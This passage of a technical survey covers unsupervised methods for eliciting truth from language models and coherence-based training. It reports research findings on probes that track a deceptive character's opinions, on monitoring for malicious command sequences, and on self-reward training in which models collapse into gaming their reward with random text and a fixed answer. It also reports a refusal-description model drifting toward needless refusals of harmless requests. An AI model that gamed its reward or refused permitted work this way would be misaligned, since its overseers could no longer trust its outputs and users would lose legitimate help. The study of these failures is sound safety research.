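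For the same reason, this defence sometimes excludes the truth. If the right answer to every training question is yes, no linear probe can answer them all correctly. If the right answer is yes to 99 questions and no to one, the differences between the two totals must still average zero, so a correct probe would need a difference on the question whose answer is no that is 99 times as large as the average difference on the others. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of questions with each answer, but this requires knowing the answers.

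Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions with six models, all small and old by current standards. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of these sets, the method's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (after an adjustment that made half of the answers yes) and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions reduced UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, but the method's accuracy was 82.1% without the misleading examples and 83.8% with them. They did not test models that were actively lying, because they knew of no suitable set-up.

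Swapping credences of 1 and 0 leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine which of the probe's two groups of answers is the true one. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate, which requires some labels. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the true group without labels. Suppose P is true and Q is false. A probe that reverses every answer rejects P but accepts both Q and "P and Q", which is a contradiction. But conjunctions can't expose a probe whose answers consistently describe some other possible world.

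### Features that fit the loss as well as truth does

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach a loss of zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and suppose the probe assigns credence h to the "Yes" text and 1 − h to the "No" text. The two credences add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. In this example, the probe's answers depend only on whether the number of letters is even. The earlier argument about 2^n possible worlds therefore also applies to a training loss.

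Real probes never reach exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers imperfect ones. Suppose a probe gives credences of 0.8 and 0.3, and we want it to answer no instead of yes. Subtracting each credence from 1 gives 0.2 and 0.7. The consistency term stays at 0.01, and the corrected confidence term stays at 0.04. By doing this on selected questions, we can make any probe give whatever answers we like without changing its loss.

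These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe may be unable to read the number of letters from the activations. The probe learns different things depending on which features are prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see whether trained probes pick out truth in practice.

In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. In many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in the probe's starting weights, the probe perfectly separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

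Both texts in a pair end in the same random word, so a probe that read only that word would give both texts the same credence and have a loss of at least 0.2. The successful probes must have read a combination of the word and the answer, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Subtracting the averages doesn't remove this combination, because it is present in about half of each group.

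A more realistic version replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert that everyone copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A version of Google's T5 model trained to follow instructions was more resistant, but showed a similar pattern when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer, not her opinion itself.

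In a third experiment, the examples in the prompt showed that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt never stated her opinion on the question being asked. Almost half the probes gave the same wrong answers as Alice about companies, while doing well on other topics. Two simpler methods that ignore the consistency rule remained accurate.

Principal component analysis (PCA), one of those simpler methods, finds the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most. In the original study by Burns and colleagues, it averaged 70.1% accuracy, close to the 71.2% for contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than expected from their accuracies. Contrast-consistent search may therefore owe its success much more to the contrast pairs than to its coherence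 requirement.

### Replies and attempted fixes

Collin Burns suggested that only a few features in a model behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

Another reply is to test rules of probability beyond negation. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to exclude crude distractions such as "Banana" and "Shed", but not the beliefs of a simulated character. If the character's beliefs are coherent, they satisfy every rule of probability that the truth satisfies.

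*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove the distraction instead. It notes that contrast-consistent search assumes that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is gone. Its method groups similar contrast pairs and subtracts the averages within each group. If one group contains all the "Banana" prompts, every "positive" text in it has the same combination of word and answer, so subtracting the group's average removes that combination. This works only if the groups match the distraction. Later researchers tried the method on mathematics problems with a professor's opinion added, and accuracy did not appreciably improve.

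### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a different defence. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels a set of statements true or false and then trains the model on those labels. It looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. The score is

α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements) − number of contradictions.

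Here xᵢ is a statement, yᵢ is its label, and α is a weight that Wen and colleagues set between 20 and 50. The sum is the mutual predictability. To calculate it, they show the model all the labelled statements except one, ask for the missing label, and repeat this for every statement.

Mutual predictability excludes most of the 2^n ways to label n independent statements, because most follow no pattern the model could learn. But it strongly favours giving every statement the same label. The table shows this for 100 statements, using invented but plausible probabilities.

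| Labels | Probability of each label given the others | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | −69.3 |
| Correct | 0.9 | −10.5 |
| All the same | 0.99 | −1.0 |

Wen and colleagues penalise contradictions to rule out giving every statement the same label, but the penalty alone may be too weak. Suppose the 100 statements form 50 opposite pairs, such as "answer A is better than answer B" and "answer B is better than answer A". Calling every statement true produces 50 contradictions, and the formula counts each one twice. With α at 50, this solution scores about −150, which is higher than the correct labels' score of about −527. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

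1. Choose eight statements and label them at random.
2. Pick another statement and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the existing labels.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, consider the consistent ways to label the two statements and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with some probability, which is smaller for larger drops and shrinks as the search continues.
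5. Return to step 2. The search can revisit statements that already have labels.

The search occasionally accepts a worse score so that it doesn't get stuck with its early mistakes. Starting with eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately in a test with a small model.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on four tasks using Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta. The model had to judge answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and identify which of two blog posts had a male author. The table gives the accuracy after training on each kind of label and the accuracy of contrast-consistent search.

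| Task | Labels from the search | Comparison labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | Not tested |

People identified the author's gender only 60% of the time, so the method recovered an ability that the model would not have learned from human labels. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant performed as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

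They also designed a task on which the method should fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. The search can only find concepts that the model already associates with the task. This is a serious limitation if the model's idea of a "true" claim is closer to what people usually say than to what is actually true.

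### Whether the rule also blocks "everything is false"

Wen and colleagues use the rule "two different answers cannot both be true" for TruthfulQA and GSM8K. This excludes calling every answer true, but not calling every answer false. For Alpaca, the rule is that "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". Read literally, this also allows both statements to be false, but an example in the paper's appendix requires opposite labels for such pairs, which excludes calling every comparison true or every comparison false.

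| Labels | TruthfulQA and GSM8K | Alpaca, opposite labels required |
|---|---|---|
| Everything true | Blocked | Blocked |
| Everything false | Allowed | Blocked |
| Random, but obeying the rule | Allowed | Allowed |

Requiring at least one true answer is not always a valid way to close this gap. Wen and colleagues sampled their GSM8K solutions from language models, so every solution to a problem might be wrong. The requirement would be sound for TruthfulQA, whose questions come with both true and false answers, if the search included all the answers to each question.

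When Wen and colleagues removed the rules, the Alpaca labels almost always collapsed into a single label, but the TruthfulQA labels rarely did. The rules were therefore essential on Alpaca, where they block both kinds of collapse, and much less important on TruthfulQA, where they block only one. Something else must usually prevent the search from labelling every TruthfulQA answer false, possibly its starting point and small steps. It starts from a mixture of random labels and changes them one at a time, so it may never reach the all-false solution even if that solution would score higher. This protection would depend on how the search runs, so it would not be guaranteed for other questions or models.

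### Stress tests of the assumptions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests used unusually favourable questions. They created three kinds of harder test, each removing something a defence relies on.

| Defence | What it blocks | What it relies on | How the test removes this |
|---|---|---|---|
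| Subtracting averages | Yes to every question | A mixture of right answers | Nearly all training examples have the same answer |
| Confidence term | Constant half | Questions that have definite answers | Some questions are matters of opinion |
| Mutual predictability | Random labels | Truth being the most prominent pattern | The prompts contain another prominent pattern |

They tested contrast-consistent search, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models. In place of internal coherence maximization, they used a related method that needs less compute and had produced similar accuracy in previous work. It repeatedly labels examples using its own earlier labels. They also trained a probe on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, and applied it to the hard ones.

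Canavan and colleagues had the model choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem. To add a prominent pattern, they included a remark that a professor supported one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion reduced accuracy the most because it was the most prominent of the three patterns to the model.

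Patterns already in the data caused similar problems, even when the prompt asked the intended question. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except repeated labelling gave answers that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better.

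In the test with few examples of one answer, the methods had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from ones that downloaded and ran a harmful program. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a safe sequence received a better score than a malicious one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75. The probe trained on easy questions doesn't use these examples, so the imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Most examples will also have the same answer when truth-finding is used to monitor for rare failures, which is an important use.

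On mathematics, contrast-consistent search and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct, as the argument about averages predicts. But when every training solution was wrong, they did as well as with a balanced set, or better. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising. It is consistent with the argument, which shows only that a linear probe cannot reject every training example. The probe can still learn to rank wrong solutions by plausibility, and that ranking might carry over to correct ones.

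The third test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from variation among the mathematics scores. The share is 100% if the mathematics scores vary and every opinion gets the average mathematics score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, which means their scores were about as extreme for opinions as for mathematics. Some of these methods still scored over 0.8 at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

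We would expect this from contrast-consistent search, because its loss is 0.25 for an answer of one half and 0 for any firm and consistent opinion. The other methods have no confidence term, so that term can't be the only cause.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined many different probes, in the hope that some would track the truth. The other trained a single probe on the unsupervised loss together with some easy labelled questions. Both helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

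### Coherence as a preference for simple explanations

Internal coherence maximization comes within about one percentage point of training on correct labels, which is puzzling if coherence can't identify the truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It uses "coherence" to mean the logarithm of the joint probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers. To distinguish this from obeying the laws of probability, we can call it joint predictability.

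To calculate the joint probability of a list of answers, we multiply the probability of the first answer by the probability of the second given the first, and so on through the list. In one of their examples, a model has to guess which sauces someone puts on burgers and on fries. Mayonnaise has a probability of 0.30 for each food, which is lower than the 0.35 for mustard on burgers and the 0.35 for ketchup on fries. But people who use mayonnaise on one food always use it on the other, so mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 0.30, compared with 0.175 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries.

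Internal coherence maximization uses a slightly different quantity, mutual predictability, which predicts each label from all the others instead of only from the earlier ones. This gives higher scores to patterns that support themselves. Suppose a model that has seen k labels, all of them "false", gives the next "false" a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2). For 100 labels that are all "false", the joint probability is 1/101, with a logarithm of −4.6, while the mutual predictability is 100 × log(100/101), or −1.0. The joint probability is lower because it includes the early predictions, made from few or no labels, whereas mutual predictability bases every prediction on the other 99. Both scores are still very high for the all-false answer.

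Joint predictability has a natural interpretation as simplicity. An efficient code uses fewer bits for more probable messages, so a jointly predictable set of answers has a short description. Statisticians often prefer simple explanations because complicated ones can fit the known cases by luck. Qiu and colleagues prove a version of this. If N questions with known answers are a random sample, then with probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of every set of answers on all the questions differs from its accuracy on the known ones by at most

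√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N),

where L is the length of the description in bits. With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, this is 0.15 for a 20-bit description and 0.32 for a 100-bit one.

The bound doesn't protect against trivial answers by itself. In the example above, the all-false answer takes only about 7 bits to describe, so it will be about as accurate on new questions as on the known ones, but its accuracy may be low on both. We need the known answers to exclude it, and without them the bound gives no information about accuracy.

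Qiu and colleagues reply that the known answers are already in the pretrained model, which has learned from a vast amount of mostly accurate text. The search adds no labels, but it relies on information from this earlier training, so on their account these methods are only partly unsupervised. They prove that the pretrained model that best approximates the source of the data gives the best worst-case guarantee of a particular kind. They note that this guarantee is a lower bound on accuracy and doesn't show that the method beats its rivals in practice. Their claim that a search can succeed without an explicit term for accuracy on known answers is still a conjecture.

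The account gives a condition for success. The complete set of true answers must be more predictable to the model than a typical set drawn from the model at random, though some individual true answers can still be unlikely under the model. If a model answers 100 unrelated questions and gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 each time, the condition holds only if fewer than 10 of those answers are wrong, so the model must not be overconfident. If the condition fails, the search may settle on answers that fit together but are false. Checking the condition requires knowing the true answers to at least a sample of the questions.

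Qiu and colleagues report both successes and failures. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems, using its other answers as examples. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round required knowing the correct answers. In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern, so the researchers drew half of the revisions from the original model's predictions.

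Qiu and colleagues also asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to mathematics problems and for deliberately deceptive ones. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, found the deceptive solutions more plausible when given them one at a time. But honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable than deceptive ones did. Qiu and colleagues suggest that being plausible across many related questions amounts to being truthful. The results for Alice are a reason to doubt this, because a consistent character can be plausible across many questions without being right.

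They also had Claude 3.5 Haiku revise its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation" to explore biochemical creativity. The answers had become more alike, but the pattern they shared was a tone of voice unrelated to biology.

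## Training models to be coherent, and how training collapses into trivial answers

A developer can train a model to have coherent credences by using an incoherence measure as a penalty. Like the search for consistent labels, this doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But the penalty is zero for every coherent set of credences, so it doesn't favor one coherent set over another.

Suppose a model gives 0.9 to P and 0.5 to not-P. It can remove the penalty by lowering the second credence to 0.1, by lowering the first to 0.5, or by lowering both by 0.2. Training tends to produce whichever change is easiest. Answering 0.5 to everything removes the penalty on every negation pair, and it may be easier than learning which statements are true.

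### Betting loss as a penalty

A complete coherence test measures the largest profit that an opponent can guarantee with one unit of stakes. Andrews proposes using this profit as a training penalty. The developer keeps the model's assigned role fixed and describes each event in several ways, so that the penalty also covers contradictions between wordings.

The opponent's best bets determine how training changes the credences. If the opponent stakes b on a statement, raising that statement's credence by a small amount x reduces the opponent's profit by bx. Training therefore raises the credences of statements the opponent buys, lowers those of statements it sells, and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose one pair of statements has credences of 0.6 and 0.6, and an independent pair has 0.59 and 0.59. The opponent bets only on the first pair, so training doesn't correct the second until the first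 has improved. A developer can avoid this by adding up the opponent's profits from small groups of statements.

Andrews suggests similar penalties for choices. In one, the model divides budgets among goods at different prices, and the penalty is zero if a single utility function could explain all its purchases. In another, it divides money among assets that pay out in different circumstances, and its choices must fit one set of beliefs and one utility function. A model can also avoid both penalties trivially by always spending an equal share of its budget on every option, because someone with logarithmic utility and no preference among the options would do the same.

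Andrews acknowledges that the beliefs and utilities behind coherent behaviour could be arbitrary and recommends using the penalties only alongside other training signals. The proposal doesn't include any training experiments.

### Patching a forecaster by arbitrage

Paleka and colleagues tried to make a forecaster more consistent without changing the underlying model. To forecast P, their ArbitrageForecaster generates a related question, such as one about not-P, and gets the base model's forecast for both. It then treats the two forecasts as market prices, calculates where a trader would move them to make the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the new price of P. When the related question is about not-P, this averages the log odds of P implied by the two forecasts.

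One round of patching doesn't guarantee consistency, because the answer to the related question would change when it was patched too. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, the patched answers to the first two are about 0.55 and 0.65. Paleka and colleagues therefore repeated the process, using each patched forecaster as the base for the next. Four rounds with all ten checks would have cost about $2,500 per question even with GPT-4o mini, so they used only one or two checks at a time.

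The table gives results on the news questions after four rounds. The first four score columns show average logarithmic profit, so lower is better.

| Patched on | Negation | Paraphrase | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
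| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every patch improved results on the check it targeted. But patching negation more than doubled the violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. Patching expected evidence improved every measure, though accuracy improved only slightly. Paleka and colleagues conclude that patching doesn't reliably improve accuracy or results on the other checks.

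The negation patch may have worsened other checks by pushing forecasts towards 0.5, though nobody has tested this explanation. For example, if the base model gives 0.2 to P and 0.3 to not-P, the patched forecast for P is 0.43. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes the negation check but fails the "but", conditional and chained conditional checks, the three that worsened most.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to score well without forecasting any better. They suggest having an adversary look for checks that the model is likely to fail.

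### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy trained models on a coherence penalty. The first experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the small models whose answers had differed between question formats. Four control runs trained the model only to answer factual questions correctly. Four other runs used the same questions but added an ideal bettor's profit to the loss. The bettor could bet on a statement and its negation within one format, for a profit of |a + b − 1|/2, where a and b are the model's credences in the two, or on the same statement in two formats, for a profit of half the difference between the credences.

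The table shows the averages over the four runs on statements not in the training data. The last row covers questions that require chaining comparisons, such as inferring that A is taller than C when A is taller than B and B is taller than C.

| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median negation incoherence | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Average profit across formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
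| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on chained comparisons | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% |

Training on facts alone made the model more accurate but less coherent about negations, so learning more facts doesn't necessarily make a model more coherent. The penalty almost eliminated incoherence about negations, but it left the model less accurate than the control.

The averages combine very different runs. One run reached a negation incoherence of 0.006 while matching the control's accuracy on both facts and chained comparisons. Two others collapsed and did no better than guessing on chained comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, every credence was 0.5 (constant half). In the other, the credences were extreme and mutually consistent but no longer related to the truth, like a single-world answer.

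Correct answers to the factual questions would have minimised both parts of the loss, so neither collapse was the best available solution. The successful run came close to that minimum. In the collapsed runs, training seems to have settled on coherent answers before the model had learned enough about the facts.

### Adding a penalty for inaccurate credences

Dragonevskiy's second experiment added a Brier penalty for statements whose truth value was known. If a statement was true, its target was 1 and its negation's target was 0. Statements about fictional things had no target, because 0.5 can be the honest answer to them.

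The table shows how this changes the loss on a pair when P is true. It uses the weights from the main runs, 0.3 for the bettor's profit and 0.5 for each squared error, and leaves out the ordinary loss on factual questions.

| Credences in P and not-P | Coherence penalty | Brier penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (constant half) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 1 (reversed) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
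| 1 and 1 (uniform assent) | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

With only the coherence penalty, the first three rows tie. The Brier penalty separates them, but only on statements whose truth is known. Any coherent answer about a fictional statement still has a penalty of zero, so the method relies on the model generalizing what it learns from the known statements to the rest.

Over ten runs, median negation incoherence fell to 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for the control. Average profit across formats fell to 0.041, compared with 0.116 for the control. Accuracy on facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for the control, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set beforehand. Of the other two, one had clearly deteriorated, and one scored 84.0% on chained comparisons, below the required 85%.

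The second experiment also gave the coherence penalty less weight, but this wasn't essential to preventing collapse, because four further runs with the original weight averaged 95.1% on chained comparisons. In another change, Dragonevskiy scored the model every 200 steps on a validation set for coherence and accuracy on known facts, and kept the best version. This selection is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it could have discarded versions that had begun to collapse. Both the Brier penalty and the selection use known answers, so the method is no longer label-free, whichever of them prevented collapse.

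A later experiment separated the contributions of the two penalties by removing the coherence penalty and keeping everything else.

| Training | Median negation incoherence | Average profit across formats |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier penalty and coherence penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The Brier penalty alone reduced negation incoherence by a factor of 2.4, as expected, because its targets for a statement and its negation always add up to 1. It did not reduce the disagreement between formats. That improvement came from the coherence penalty, the only part of the loss that compares the two formats directly.

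### Other models and new wordings

The method was less stable with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Negation incoherence fell from 0.118 to 0.000, but one of four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Dragonevskiy then tried halving the weight on coherence and, separately, raising the weight on the Brier penalty from 0.5 to 0.8. None of the four new runs collapsed, but two runs per setting is weak evidence that either change solves the problem.

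Low incoherence is also a less useful signal for this model, which had near-zero pooled incoherence and near-maximal confidence even before this training. A coherence penalty has little effect on a model that is already consistently overconfident, because the penalty doesn't apply to confident errors that fit together.

The results carried over to Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Average negation incoherence fell from 0.221 to 0.076, and five of six runs were stable. To test whether the model had only learned to respond to one phrase, Dragonevskiy replaced the trained Russian wording for "it is not the case that" with the Russian for "it is false that". Median incoherence rose from almost zero to 0.005, still 24 times lower than the control's 0.126. The model had therefore learned something more general than one phrase, but it did not apply it perfectly to new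 wording.

In ordinary text, nobody tells the bettor which statements are related. Dragonevskiy tested a partial solution by replacing the ideal bettor with a small neural network, which had to divide its stakes among four real opportunities and four decoys. In a decoy, the second statement was the negation of something unrelated to the first. The network learned to place 75% of its stakes on real opportunities, up from about 50%. The model trained against it became about as coherent as before. But accuracy on chained comparisons was only 73.5%, so learning to find the contradictions may have made training less stable.

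### Repair without training

Moving a model's answers to the nearest coherent credences, without training the model, takes much less compute. Dragonevskiy tried this on 206 pairs of real-world statements, using the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose 8.5 percentage points on negation pairs, from 52.7% to 61.2%, but fell 3.3 points on paraphrase pairs, from 50.0% to about 47%.

The fall in accuracy is consistent with the theorem that this repair always improves the Brier score, because accuracy here depends only on which side of 0.5 each credence is on. The theorem applies because, on pairs like these, minimizing the largest change and minimizing the squared distance give the same repair. The table shows two examples in which P is true.

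| Pair | Before repair | After repair | Correct answers | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and not-P | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1, then 2 | 0.50, then 0.32 |
| P and a paraphrase | 0.55 and 0.15 | 0.35 and 0.35 | 1, then 0 | 0.925, then 0.845 |

The squared error falls in both cases. In the second, the repair makes a very bad answer less bad, but it also pushes a barely correct answer below 0.5.

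Repair can change accuracy on a pair only if the two original answers contradict each other, so that one is right and one is wrong. It then brings both into line with the answer that was further from 0.5, making both right or both wrong. Accuracy therefore improves only if the answer further from 0.5 is usually the right one.

A tendency to say yes could explain why negation pairs gained more. Repairing a negation pair cancels a fixed bias towards yes, but on a paraphrase pair the bias raises both credences equally, so averaging them leaves it in place. The loss on paraphrases may also be due to chance, since the sample was small and the model was already guessing at about 50%.

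### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Researchers have more experience with a simpler kind of consistency training, which rewards a model for giving the same answer repeatedly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each math problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that matched it.

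At its peak, the method roughly doubled the model's average accuracy on three held-out competition sets. On two of the three training sets, it matched the peak accuracy from training on correct answers. But on the largest training set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's self-assigned reward suddenly rose. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

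Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal solution, because identical answers always agree. Like the single-world answer, it gives each problem one confident answer, and nothing in the reward shows when that answer is wrong.

The model may still be able to solve the problems after such a collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples in which a model trained on science questions reasoned to the correct result, but gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models which collapsed under majority voting did about as well as before on other tasks. Models rewarded directly for confidence got worse at those tasks too, because they concentrated their probability on very few tokens.

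*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards based on agreement or confidence, and with all of them performance rose and then fell. The paper attributes this to the rewards amplifying whatever the model already prefers, which helps when its initial preferences are mostly correct and hurts when they aren't. The timing of the collapse depended more on the initial model than on the details of the training method.

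### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

He and colleagues also found that training on up to 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to collapse. This is surprising, since more data usually makes it harder for a model to exploit a flaw in its reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains the result with a simple mathematical model.

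Suppose every problem has two possible answers, A and B, and the model answers A to a given problem with probability p. It tries each problem three times, and the answer it gives at least twice earns the reward. The average push on the log odds of A is then proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, so each problem by itself pushes p towards the answer to which the model already gives the higher probability.

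The model's answers to different problems also depend on shared parameters, which can give it a general tendency to answer A. Suppose the model favours A on half the problems and B on the other half. The training pushes on the shared tendency cancel at first, but random variation will tip it slightly one way, say towards A. If p is between about 0.21 and 0.79, F increases with p. Training then pushes harder towards A on the problems where the model favours A, and less hard towards B on the rest, so the shared tendency grows. Once p is outside this range for most problems, the shared tendency shrinks instead.

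The outcome depends on which happens first. With N problems, the parameters specific to each one get only 1/N of the training, so the model takes longer to become confident about individual problems. The shared tendency grows at the same rate whatever N is, so a larger training set gives it more time to take over. Ding finds that collapse begins at about

N = log(1/δ) / (s² log(F*/F₀)),

where δ is the size of the initial random tilt, s is how strongly the shared tendency affects each problem, F₀ is the size of the push at the model's starting confidence, and F* is its largest possible value, about 0.096. If a model starts with probability 0.6 on its preferred answers, F₀ is 0.048. If it starts with 0.75, F₀ is 0.094. With the same δ and s, the more confident model can train on about 27 times as many problems before it collapses.

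Ding tested the explanation on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared tendency prevented collapse, and restoring it made it return. But the formula's equivalent for real networks predicted the outcome poorly, partly because the way problems influence one another changes during training.

Ding also tried rewarding the network for using each answer equally often across a batch. This stopped it from giving the same answer to everything, but its answers then followed another shared pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell.

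### Keeping part of the comparison fixed

Training is safer if the model can't change everything that the reward compares. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) describes models that learn to mark objects in videos. When a model was rewarded for agreement among its current answers, it could converge on marking nothing. The researchers instead worked out a consensus answer for each video before this stage of training and kept it fixed. Marking nothing then earns a reward only if that was the original consensus. However, training also preserves any mistakes in the consensus.

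In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models so that their descriptions of their own behaviour matched what they did. In one task, a model simulated flips of named coins and stated each coin's probability of heads. The researchers updated the statements to fit the flips, but didn't reward the flips for fitting the statements. For coins whose probabilities the model had never seen stated, the R² of its statements (the share of variation in the true values they explained) rose from −0.40, worse than always stating the average, to 0.60. The model couldn't succeed by saying 0.5 for every coin, because the simulated coins had different biases.

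Their second task was harder to protect from trivial answers. A model described which requests it would refuse, and a panel of model judges scored whether its responses followed the description. A model that describes itself as refusing everything, and does so, is perfectly consistent. In early attempts, the model often described its rule as "be safe" in every situation, which is too vague to contradict.

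Pres and colleagues used three safeguards against trivial answers: they penalised needless refusals, continued ordinary training on instructions, and asked for specific descriptions of what the model would and wouldn't do. When they trained the descriptions, a second model that used them to write requests the first would refuse succeeded 92% of the time, instead of 36%. When they trained the behaviour instead, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. The safeguards therefore kept the model from refusing everything, but it still moved somewhat in that direction.

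The choice of requests also mattered. Qwen3-8B complied with almost everything in the training set, so a vague description fitted its behaviour as well as a precise one and earned the same reward. Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests on both sides of the line between compliance and refusal.

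## Scores that give trivial answers no credit

Fixing part of the comparison can protect training, but a tester who only wants to compare finished models can instead change the score so that trivial answers get no credit. A small test with known answers shows how well this works. It asks whether whales are mammals, whether Venus has a moon, and which of four cities is the capital of Australia. Respondents give a credence in each of the eight statements below.

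| Statement | Truth | Even split | Single-world answer | Informed respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whales are mammals | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Whales are not mammals | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Venus has a moon | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Venus has no moon | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
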